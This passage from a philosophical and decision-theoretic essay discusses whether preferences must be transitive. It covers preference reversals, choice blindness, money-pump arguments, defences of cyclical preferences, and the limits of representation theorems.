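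The philosopher Michael Bratman separates plans from preferences more sharply. On his account, an intention is more than the agent's strongest desire because it settles what she will do. She stops deliberating about the question, can arrange other plans around her decision, and tends not to reconsider it. Someone who has booked a flight doesn't reconsider the whole trip every morning. Bratman also suggests that when an agent is tempted to abandon a plan, it matters whether she would later regret giving in and be glad to have held out. This would favour Dennis keeping to his diet, but it wouldn't require him to keep to a plan that he will later think foolish.

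If Dennis refuses the cake, he may be acting on a preference or overriding one. An economist who equates preference with choice will say that he preferred the diet. On Hausman's definition, he preferred the diet if he ranked it higher at that moment, taking everything into account. He may well have done so, since everything includes his wish to be someone who keeps resolutions. But if he still ranked the cake first and refused it only because he regarded the matter as closed, his plan overrode his preference. When he does eat the cake, we shouldn't infer that he must have reordered his priorities. As Piper notes in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, that explanation would fit any action.

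Plans can even produce lasting patterns of choice where there is no preference. The graduate who could not rank teaching against nursing might toss a coin, become a teacher and turn down nursing posts for twenty years. Her record would then look like that of someone who had always preferred teaching. She may have come to prefer it, or she may not have reopened the question. An observer could learn more from what she does if her school closes and she has to choose again.

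### Reversals between choosing and pricing

Most of these characters are inventions, but psychologists have measured how stable real people's preferences are. From the late 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. A typical pair has a safe bet, which almost always wins about $4, and a long shot, which wins $16 a little less than one time in three. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Say that someone prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If these prices are the sums she finds exactly as good as the bets, then

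long shot ∼ $6 ≻ $3.50 ∼ safe bet ≻ long shot,

which is a cycle. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments. In 1979 they repeated them with real money and controls for the explanations economists would find most natural, and the reversals persisted.

Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a version without gambling. Students chose between Job A, which paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and Job B, which paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose B. Later they had to name the salary that would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as A. Most named a figure above $36,500. This implies that they preferred A to B, because B also has 5 days of holiday but pays less than the salary they named.

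The students did both tasks in one experiment, with some distractions in between, so it is unlikely that most of them changed their minds about holidays. If they had, we would also expect about as many to switch in one direction as in the other. A better explanation is that the question affects how much weight people give to each feature. Choosing makes them look for the most important difference, while naming a salary makes them trade one feature against the other. Kim reports that researchers have found such reversals in many settings, including real betting. They also tested whether people simply ignore the fact that one option is better in every respect, but that did not explain the effect.

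Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when they need them. Experiments support this for options that are close in value and hard to compare. They don't show that the same people would keep changing their minds between two jobs if one offered no holiday and half the salary of the other.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that seems more damaging. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. Otherwise they usually explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*,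 note that people's liking for the swapped option may even increase immediately afterwards.

How often people object varies a great deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants each had three answers altered, and they detected 40.5% of the changes. They caught 35.2% of the first alterations and 46.6% of the last, so some became suspicious. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents objected immediately to only about 10% of swaps but identified more than half in hindsight.

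This gap suggests that people notice swaps and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the idea with 64 people who chose between photographs, or between faces, on a computer. In 8 of 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected picture. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened on these trials whether or not the participants said anything. The results also depended strongly on how different the two pictures were. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly detect the swap but hesitate to report it. They may, for example, think they pressed the wrong key or that the swap is part of the experiment.

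Their evidence is better than asking people afterwards, since anyone who has just learned of a trick may claim to have seen through it. It still leaves some doubt, because a person whose pupils widen has registered a mismatch but may not have been aware of it, and few participants contributed data to some of the comparisons. Even so, choice blindness is now weak evidence that people have no preferences. Someone who finds two faces almost equally attractive loses very little by accepting the other photograph. The experiments do show that a fluent reason isn't proof of a lasting preference or a genuine change of mind, because people can give reasons for choices they never made.

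### Risk and values over the years

Psychologists have tracked people's attitudes to risk over periods much longer than a single session. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. Depending on the measure, people say how willing they are to take risks, report how often they do risky things such as drinking, or complete tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst. For each of these three kinds of measure, the review estimates reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

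| Kind of measure | Reliability | Range across areas of life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (occupation) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behaviour in lotteries and games | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

The choices that economists trust most are the least stable over time, while what people say about themselves is much more stable. How much people smoke is the most stable measure of all. Many smokers want to stop, so behaviour can be very stable even when it goes against a person's considered wishes.

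Different measures of risk attitude also agree poorly. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. But random error alone can keep the correlation below that, because the highest correlation two measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For stated willingness to take risks and behaviour in games, this is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, even if both reflect exactly the same attitude. Poor agreement alone therefore doesn't show that people lack a stable attitude to risk. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tried to control for problems of method and still found inconsistent results, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. They suggest that people may construct risk preferences when a researcher asks for them.

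All of these statistics compare people with each other. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation between the old and new scores would be perfect, even though everyone's preferences had changed. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a given person would make the same choices again.

Broad personal values, such as security or independence, seem to last longer than preferences between particular options. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* cites an eight-year study in which Michele Vecchione and colleagues found "substantial stability" in the values of 270 young adults, at an age when many people leave home and start work. But in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and found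 that values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. Long studies like these are rare. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most others followed people for three months to three years, often using whoever was easy to recruit.

When values do change, the cause is often visible. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three kinds of cause that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified: events that affect a whole society (such as war or economic crisis), physical decline with age, and events in a person's own life (such as marriage or retirement). Changes with these causes are more like the convert's than like Clyde's.

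### Building rankings from lasting priorities

It seems more accurate to say that people have broad, lasting priorities, from which they build rankings of particular options when they need them, than that they have no preferences until someone asks. The rankings they build aren't arbitrary. In the job experiment, most students reversed in the same direction. They presumably wanted both more money and more holiday before the experiment and still wanted both after it, but they had no fixed rate at which to trade one for the other. The evidence for lasting priorities is indirect, since studies of values rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and a person could have a stable self-image that has little effect on her choices.

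Kim's theory of rationality fits this picture. Kim distinguishes background attitudes, which are fairly stable from one decision to the next, from the judgements a person uses in a particular decision. Decision theorists usually assume that the judgements just express the attitudes, and so require a person's preferences to be coherent across all the decisions she could face. Kim replies that the person would then have to compare complete descriptions of how the world might be, and no human being can grasp even one. We are therefore not required to rank them, just as we are not required to rank sounds too high for us to hear.

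Kim therefore starts with a weaker requirement, that a person's preferences need to be coherent only relative to the goal she adopts when making a decision. The goal determines what is relevant and what counts as better. If Steve wants a cheap lunch, he should rank restaurants by price, and if he wants a quick one, by speed. He may rank the noodle bar first on Monday and the sandwich shop first on Tuesday without having changed his mind about either. As with Sen's dinner guest, an observer has to know what Steve was trying to do before she can call a cycle in his choices across several lunches incoherent.

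By itself this is too lenient, since Clyde also has coherent preferences at every choice. Kim accepts that it is only a minimal kind of rationality and builds a fuller account on it, in which people can be more or less rational. Steve and Clyde differ in where their goals come from. Steve wants a cheap lunch when he is short of money and a quick one when he is short of time, and he will still care about price and speed next month. An observer who learns this can predict where he will eat on a day when he is poor but not busy, even if he has never had a day like that before.

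## Whether cyclical preferences are impossible or only irrational

Suppose the canteen customer takes fig over grapes, grapes over melon and melon over fig, and an observer has confirmed that she hasn't changed her mind and that they both think of the fruits in the same terms. Either she has cyclical preferences, or she has no preferences among these fruits.

The customer has three faulty preferences if transitivity is a norm, which people can break just as they can reason badly. But if transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, then she has no preferences among the three fruits. Philosophers call this second reading constitutive. An adviser who accepts the normative reading can tell the customer that something is wrong with her preferences. On the constitutive reading, she has no preferences to correct, and there is no fruit she wants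 most.

### Savage's discomfort and Davidson's rods

Savage's remark about the cycle in his own preferences, mentioned earlier, gives some support to each reading. He compared these preferences to contradictory beliefs, which people really do have, and this suggests that he had all three preferences and that something was wrong with them. But he also called at least one of them "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The first half of this phrase suggests that cyclical preferences are impossible, but "not any more" implies that it used to be a preference. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper takes Savage to agree that a cycle contains no genuine preferences. It seems more natural to read him as having had three preferences and given one up once he saw them side by side.

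Davidson gave a better argument for the constitutive reading, in a passage that Veit (2024) quotes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* Suppose we compare three rods two at a time and find that the first is longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. We would suspect that a rod had expanded in the heat or that somebody had misread the result, rather than conclude that "longer than" isn't transitive, because without transitivity we couldn't use numbers to measure length. Davidson thought that we should treat "preferred to" in the same way, and try hard to interpret people as having transitive preferences.

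The economist Paul Anand replied that preferences might be more like sports results, which can be cyclical, than like lengths. He claimed only that we have no reason to prefer Davidson's comparison, not that his own is correct. Rods also differ from people because we can check whether a rod has expanded by taking its temperature, but we often have no separate way to check whether we have misread someone's preferences.

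As Marcia Cavell explains in the introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson held that a creature must be largely rational to have a mind at all, which made particular cases of irrationality hard to explain. His solution was that someone can accept each of two contradictory claims if she keeps them apart, even though she could not accept both together. We could likewise say that Savage could have his three cyclical preferences as long as he didn't think about them together.

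This suggests a compromise in which an agent's preferences must be mostly transitive to count as preferences at all, but can be intransitive in particular cases. In the holiday questionnaire described earlier, the median respondent was inconsistent over six of the 84 sets of three packages, and it would be odd to say that this person had no preferences about those holidays. If nearly every set had been inconsistent, we would have much less reason to say that the person preferred anything. Like our ordinary use of the word "preference", the compromise sets no exact limit on how much inconsistency is allowed.

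### Piper's derivation

Piper wants to prove the stronger claim that a cycle is a strict contradiction, of the form "P and not P". In ordinary logical notation, F ≻ G, G ≻ H and H ≻ F don't have this form. They are three different sentences that could all be true, like "Ann phoned Bea, Bea phoned Cleo, and Cleo phoned Ann". Adding transitivity gives "F ≻ H and H ≻ F", which still has the form "P and Q", so we also need asymmetry to get a contradiction.

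The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff suggested to Piper a proof that a preference cycle leads to a contradiction. It defines F ≻ H as "F ≽ H, and not H ≽ F", which makes strict preference asymmetric by definition. The cycle and transitivity then imply both F ≽ H and not F ≽ H. Piper objects that ≽ looks like a mathematical relation such as "greater than or equal to" but actually stands for a person's attitude to a pair of options. If we replace each comparison with a single letter, we still get a contradiction, but we can't see that it involves preferences or cycles.

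Piper is right that attitudes need special care. A diner may prefer the house red to the Merlot without knowing that the house red is the Merlot, and we shouldn't conclude that she prefers a wine to itself. So anyone who derives a contradiction from a person's preferences has to describe the options as that person thinks of them. But this doesn't refute Wolff's proof, because statements about attitudes can still contradict each other. Love is an attitude, and "Romeo loves Juliet" contradicts "Romeo does not love Juliet".

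Piper's notation makes the attitude explicit. P(F.~G) means that the chooser prefers F and not G, or "this one, not that one". The dot stands for "and", the tilde for "not", and the full version also has a letter for the chooser. Within one pair of brackets, we can apply the usual rules of logic to the options, but Piper's No-Trespass Rule forbids combining the contents of different brackets. Without this rule, P(F.~G) and P(G.~H) would give us both "not G" and "G", and anyone who ranked three options in a sensible order would contradict herself.

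Volume II then lists five criteria for a genuine preference. Connectivity requires the chooser to be able to compare any two of the options, and ordinality requires the ranking to have a lowest member. The other three do the work in the proof:

- Irreflexivity: ~P(F.~F). Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- Asymmetry: if P(F.~G), then ~P(G.~F).
- Transitivity: if P(F.~G) and P(G.~H), then P(F.~H).

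Piper applies them to Rex, who made a cycle of choices because he forgot the earlier ones.

| Step | Claim | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P(F.~G) | Rex's ranking at t1 |
| 2 | P(G.~H) | His ranking at t2 |
| 3 | P(H.~F) | His ranking at t3 |
| 4 | P(G.~F) | Steps 2 and 3, by transitivity |
| 5 | P(F.~F) | Steps 1 and 4, by transitivity |
| 6 | ~P(F.~F) | Irreflexivity |

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. Piper also gives a shorter proof that uses asymmetry. Steps 1 and 2 give P(F.~H) by transitivity, and asymmetry then rules out step 3.

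Both proofs assume transitivity, so they can't establish it. Without transitivity, Rex's three rankings are compatible with irreflexivity and asymmetry, just as in rock, paper, scissors nothing beats itself and no two things beat each other, yet rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The new notation doesn't change this, since the same steps in the old notation lead to F ≻ F. It does show "F and not F" inside the brackets at step 5, but we can say that someone wants something contradictory without contradicting ourselves. A child, for example, may want to go to the party and also want not to go. Piper therefore needs irreflexivity as a separate criterion.

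Piper is glad that transitivity isn't a truth of logic, because people do sometimes choose in cycles. Piper instead makes it part of the definition of a genuine preference. By that definition, no genuine preferences form a cycle. Piper's reason for accepting the definition is that a minimally consistent chooser follows it, but, as we saw, minimal consistency already includes transitivity. The derivation is therefore a precise statement of the constitutive reading, but someone who accepts the normative reading can agree with every step and still say that Rex has three preferences that break a rule.

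### Mr. S. and the department head

The most famous argument that cyclical preferences are irrational is the money pump. Davidson and colleagues published the first version in 1955 and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Its victim, Mr. S., prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A cynical department head knows his preferences and offers him the assistant professorship first.

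| Swap | He gives up | He gets | Bribes so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | $25 |
| 2 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | $50 |
| 3 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $75 |

If the third bribe is the same size as the others, Mr. S. is back where he started with $75 less, and the department head can begin again. For Davidson and colleagues, the bribes only illustrate the problem. They hold that a rational choice is one where the agent prefers no other available option to the one she takes, and Mr. S. can't make such a choice among the three posts.

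The argument assumes that Mr. S. has cyclical preferences, so it can't help an observer decide whether he does. If we saw only the three swaps, we could say that he paid the $75 because he changed his mind, like a shopper who pays to exchange a coat and then wants the first one back. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rules out this explanation by stipulating that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. But on the constitutive reading, nobody could have those preferences, so there would be nobody to exploit. The money pump therefore shows at most that cyclical preferences are bad to have if they are possible.

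It also assumes that Mr. S. cares about money, that he will pay something for each improvement, and that he considers each offer on its own. Critics have mostly attacked the last assumption. Suppose he knows in advance that he will get exactly these three offers. He can see that if he becomes a full professor, he will pay to be an assistant again. So when he is an associate professor, he refuses the second swap, because it would lead him back to the assistant's post, which he likes less. He has then paid $25 once for a post he prefers to his original one, and he hasn't been foolish.

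*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a way to exploit someone who plans ahead like this. To adapt it to Mr. S., suppose he is already a full professor and the department head announces three offers. The negotiation ends if he accepts one.

1. He can pay $25 and stay a full professor.
2. If he refuses, he can become an associate professor.
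3. If he refuses that too, he can become an assistant professor. Otherwise he remains a full professor and pays nothing.

Mr. S. reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer he would become an assistant professor, since he prefers that to being a full professor. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would choose associate. So at the first offer he is choosing between paying $25 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor. He prefers being a full professor by more than $25, so he pays. He could have kept the same job without paying by refusing all three offers, but he knows he wouldn't refuse them all.

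Some earlier versions assumed the agent would trust himself to choose rationally later even if he had just chosen irrationally, which is a strong assumption. The version with Mr. S. doesn't need this assumption, because each choice his reasoning recommends ends the negotiation. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000.

Mr. S. could avoid losing money by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, if a resolution can make it rational to turn down something he prefers. He could also give up one of his three preferences. Gustafsson replies that if Mr. S. has to give up his cyclical preferences to avoid losing money, the argument has succeeded. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being open to exploitation is always a sign of irrationality. It need not be when the exploiter knows something the victim doesn't.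 But Mr. S. knows everything the department head knows and pays only because of his own preferences, so his case is harder to excuse.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to only some violations of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that preferences can be intransitive without forming a cycle. For example, someone may prefer F to G and G to H but be indifferent between F and H. (Gustafsson had tried to extend the argument to these cases with lotteries.) The example is also a problem for Piper's claim in Volume II to show that transitivity and the ban on cycles are logically equivalent. Piper's proof gives each option a single truth value throughout, so "F and not G" and "G and not H" can't both be true. As a result, neither condition ever applies, and both hold trivially.

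### Whether a cycle needs time

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the series of bribes was unnecessary. The department head could put all three contracts on the desk and tell Mr. S. to take one. Whichever he takes, he prefers one of the others, so he has to choose against his preferences. If this is the problem with cyclical preferences, it doesn't matter whether he could foresee the swaps or stick to a plan.

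Piper replied in 2014 that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If Mr. S. takes the full professorship, that is the post he prefers most, and nothing about the choice suggests that he would rather have another. If the department head instead asks him to pick a complete ranking, he has six strict rankings to choose from, and all of them are transitive. We could say that he chose against his preferences only if an earlier choice had shown different ones. Piper concludes that cycles, and therefore money pumps, necessarily take time.

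Piper admits that this argument assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which a person's choices determine their preferences, and defends the assumption by saying that Davidson and colleagues certainly didn't reject the theory. But, as we saw, they suggested treating preferences as lasting dispositions and choices only as evidence of them. Piper doesn't accept the theory either, and suggests in the same article that there is more than enough reason to reject it.

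If preferences are actual choices, Piper is right. Mr. S. needs three choices to make a cycle, and he can't choose against a preference that is just the choice he is making. If preferences are dispositions or states of mind, he can have all three preferences at once. Even while he is asleep, it may be true that he would take the full professorship over the associate's post, the associate's over the assistant's, and the assistant's over the full professorship. Piper's point then applies only to the evidence, because an observer needs several choices, or another source such as Mr. S.'s own account of his reasons, to discover the cycle.

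But Gustafsson also needs to show that it is irrational to take one of the three contracts. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou objects that this begs the question. If someone likes each option less than some other, he has to take one he likes less than another, and the two sides disagree about whether that makes him irrational. Gustafsson's 2022 book discusses a more lenient rule, which forbids taking an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Mr. S. prefers the assistant's post to the full professorship, but not to the associate's post, which the full professorship beats. So this rule allows him to take the full professorship and, by the same reasoning, either of the other posts. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that critics can also adapt the usual objections to the money pump to a single choice. In the 2022 book, Gustafsson relies mainly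 on sequences of offers, and says only that regretting any choice from the three "may be a sign of irrationality in itself".

### Defences of rational cycles

Some philosophers think that cyclical preferences can be perfectly reasonable. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes Fred, who is hungry and can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. Spending another $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But $4 does matter, and he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann uses numbers to show how much better or worse each change is for Fred:

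| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, although he cares only about taste. Kurt is irrational because we can't see how he could arrive at these preferences. Two ordinary facts explain Fred's preferences. He cares about more than one thing, and a difference of $4 matters more than twice as much to him as a difference of $2. Baumann adds that Fred can't do any better, so we can't say that he ought to.

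If we add up Fred's three changes, the gains and losses in taste cancel out, but he comes out 0.797 ahead on money. He has returned to the same $2 pizza, so he should have gained nothing. This happens because he counts the two $2 price increases as a combined loss of 0.002 and the single $4 saving as a gain of 0.799. Baumann would answer that the sum is meaningless, because options have no value of their own and we can only compare them in pairs. This position is consistent, but it means that Fred can't say how much the pizza is worth to him, only how it compares with something else.

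The claim that Fred can't do better is also doubtful. He could decide how much extra he is willing to pay for a better lunch and apply the same rate to every pair. Savage said he found it easy to reverse one preference in a cycle. Baumann replies to the money pump argument that Fred would see what was happening and refuse to trade. But the version in which Mr. S. pays to keep his own job works even on people who see what is happening. Baumann's better reply is that if Fred has good reasons for each preference, losing money is a misfortune he can't be blamed for. Baumann's critics deny that Fred has good reasons for all three preferences together.

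Another of Baumann's arguments starts from differences too small to notice. A coffee drinker gets one cent for each grain of sugar in her cup. She can't taste a single grain, so she always prefers one more grain and one more cent. But 10,000 grains would disgust her, and she would rather have one grain and one cent than drink that cup for $100. Davidson and colleagues had discussed a similar series, without the payments, in which each option seems as good as the next. They answered that someone who thinks the first option better than the last must accept that at least two neighbours differ in value, even if she can't tell which. Gustafsson suggests how she could detect such a difference. If one lump of sugar tastes different from three, but two lumps taste the same as three, that is itself a noticeable difference between one lump and two.

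Andreou defends cycles using a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that gives him a tiny electric current, and he receives $10,000 each time he permanently turns it up by one setting. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go higher, but by the end he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to zero. Andreou thinks that his preferences may be reasonable, and that to be rational he only has to stop while his situation is still acceptable. This is sensible advice, but to follow it he must refuse the next $10,000 at some point. If he then prefers to stop, all things considered, he no longer has the preferences that made up the cycle. If he still prefers to go on, he is acting against a preference, and it is unclear why being rational would require that if nothing were wrong with the preference.

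Veit reports a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues (2007) in which cyclical choices can even help an animal survive. The animal chooses between three ways of finding food, which differ in their chance of success and their risk of predation. At some intermediate levels of energy reserves, the strategy that gives the animal the best chance of surviving the winter produces intransitive choices. Cyclical choices alone are therefore not enough reason to call an animal irrational. The model doesn't show that the animal has cyclical preferences, because we can describe it as following one strategy that serves a single goal. Veit concludes that transitivity is an idealisation that suits some purposes and not others, rather than something true or false of rational agents in general. An economist may need it to assign utilities, while a biologist who studies foraging may do better without it.

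In Volume II, Piper denies that Gertrude's ice-cream preferences are a typical cycle, because Gertrude prefers each flavour only in some respect: chocolate for sweetness, vanilla for taste and coffee for texture. This is a good defence if Gertrude is just describing what she likes about ice cream, since a film critic can consistently prefer one film for its script and another for its acting. But if Gertrude can have only one scoop, she needs to know which flavour she prefers overall.

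Piper's solution is for Gertrude to rank the properties. If she puts sweetness first, then taste, then texture, chocolate comes first because it is the sweetest. Vanilla and coffee are equally sweet, so taste decides between them and vanilla comes second. This gives her an ordering, but she has to give up her preference for coffee over chocolate. So Piper has shown how Gertrude could remove the cycle, but hasn't shown that Gertrude could reasonably keep it.

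Ranking the properties doesn't always prevent a cycle either. Mr. S. already ranks prestige first, except when the difference in salary is large, and this exception produces his cycle. Few people rank the properties of ice cream as strictly as Gertrude must to avoid a cycle. She must choose by sweetness whenever two flavours differ in it, even if the difference is tiny and the other flavour is much smoother.

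## Transitive choices without preferences

A cycle in an agent's choices is some reason to doubt that it has preferences, but an ordering is much less reason to believe that it does. As we saw, someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three fruits has a three in four chance of making choices that fit an ordering. Some machines make choices that fit an ordering every time, and hardly anyone thinks these machines have preferences.

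### Orderings by chance

Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair of n options. Each option meets n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each choice can go two ways, which makes 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns, and with fair coins they are all equally likely. There are n! ways to rank the options without ties (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Each ranking settles every pair, and any two rankings disagree about at least one pair, so exactly n! of the patterns fit an ordering. The chance that coin tosses produce one is therefore

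n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit an ordering | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The chance of transitive choices falls quickly because each new option has to fit in with all the earlier ones. When a sixth option joins five already in order, the five coin tosses between it and the others can come out in 32 ways. Only six of these give it a definite place in the order, at the top, at the bottom or in one of the four gaps between.

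An agent that always follows a ranking will always make choices that fit an ordering. With three options, it is only 4/3 times as likely to do so as someone who chooses by tossing a coin for each pair. With six options, it is about 46 times as likely.

The formula also applies to some choosers that don't look random. An animal that always goes left will fit an ordering exactly as often as coin flips would, provided the experimenter randomizes which option goes on which side. If the experimenter always puts the larger portion on the left, the same animal will seem to have a perfect ranking of portion sizes.

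Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, had 40 female fish choose between males of different sizes, two at a time. Of the 40 females, 36 (90%) ranked their three males transitively. If all the females had chosen at random, about 30 would be expected to do so, and the chance of 36 or more would be only about 1.6%. The females were therefore probably not all choosing at random, but a transitive ordering from a single fish is weak evidence about how that fish chose. A more useful result is that females favoured one male over another more strongly when choosing between their first and last choices than between males next to each other in their ranking. We would have no reason to expect this difference if they chose at random.

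### Balances, alphabets and lookup tables

Repeating the choices easily rules out chance, since fifteen coin flips seldom come out the same way twice. But repetition doesn't show whether a system designed to choose transitively has preferences.

A pair of scales tips towards the heavier object. If one object outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, the first outweighs the third, so the scales never produce a cycle. The machine mentioned earlier, which releases fruit by alphabetical order, never produces one either. Nor does a computer program that looks up each pair in a table, provided that the table's entries follow a ranking.

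| System | Why its choices are transitive | What it does with a new option | What it does when an option goes bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Each object has one weight | Compares it at once | Tips as before |
| Alphabet rule | Each name has one place in the alphabet | Compares it at once | Picks as before |
| Lookup table | Someone filled it in that way | Gives no answer | Picks as before |

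The balance resembles a chooser in that it compares all objects on a single scale, weight, which explains why its choices are transitive. But it makes no difference to the balance which object goes down. It would tip the same way if the heavier object were poisonous, and if we jammed the pan, it would do nothing else to bring the object down.

The alphabet rule depends on the name of the fruit. If the canteen relabels its grapes "black grapes", they move ahead of the figs, though the fruit is the same. A customer who preferred figs would keep taking them after the change.

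In the lookup table, each entry is independent of the others. Suppose it covers six fruits and the grapes go mouldy. Someone would have to rewrite all five entries that involve grapes, whereas in an agent that stores one value for grapes, a single change would alter all five choices. A bigger table could cover such changes in advance. If each fruit may be fresh or mouldy, the bowl has 64 possible states with 15 pairs in each, so the table needs 960 entries. A large enough table could therefore pass any test that an observer has time to run. But as the tests become more varied, a table becomes a less plausible explanation of the choices, because someone must have foreseen every test. If the entries were always sensible, we would also suspect that whoever wrote them had preferences.

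A philosopher who treats preferences as dispositions might reply that the balance has a very simple preference. But anyone who knows the weights can already predict what the balance will do, so ascribing a preference to it wouldn't help with prediction.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

The weights give the balance a utility function, in the sense that the object with the higher number always wins. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, provided that the preferences meet certain conditions, including transitivity. The agent then prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This match doesn't by itself show that the agent has the corresponding beliefs and desires.

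Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. They point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as some possible maximiser of expected utility would.

Other descriptions fit the same choices. Suppose the canteen customer can choose between two raffle tickets. The first wins a fig, worth 6 to her, if it rains, and the second wins grapes, worth 4, if the noon train is late. On the standard description, she assigns a probability of 1/2 to rain and 2/3 to a late train. The expected utilities are 6 × 1/2 = 3 and 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67, so she takes the first ticket.

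Now replace each probability p with a different measure of confidence, Meacham and Weisberg's b = 1/(1−p) − 2, which they set to infinity when p is 1. Her confidence in rain is now 0 and her confidence in a late train is 1. Suppose she also follows a different rule, multiplying the value of each prize by 1 − 1/(b+2). The results are again 3 and about 2.67, and she takes the same ticket.

The two descriptions imply the same choices in every case, because the new rule undoes the change in the numbers. But b isn't a probability. Rain and no rain each get 0, so they don't add up to 1, and an impossible event gets −1. She also doesn't maximise expected utility by these numbers, since multiplying each prize by b gives 0 for the first ticket and 4 for the second. The theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only if we have already assumed that her beliefs are probabilities and that she follows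 the expected utility rule.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepted this in 2000 and concluded that the descriptions differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. On his view, the only real facts about the customer are those on which all the descriptions agree. She is more confident that the train will be late than that it will rain, but there is no fact about how much more. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves out too much. Nobody has to think before choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien takes longer, presumably because the difference in confidence is smaller. The time an agent spends deliberating is therefore evidence about her that a list of her choices doesn't include.

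Even if Zynda is right about degrees of belief, a tireless teller and a bank machine differ in more than notation. To apply the representation to the agent, we must also assume that the agent's real beliefs and desires are the ones the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe, and the theorem still assigns him his old desires. Perhaps nobody could be in such a state, but that is a claim about psychology, which the theorem doesn't establish.

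We could instead define beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns. Then any agent that meets the conditions has them automatically, and telling it to maximise expected utility is pointless because it already does. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they assign must match the agent's degrees of belief.

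### Changing the outcome

The balance tips the same way whatever happens as a result. A good test for preference is therefore to change how good an outcome is and see whether the agent's behaviour changes before it can learn a new response.

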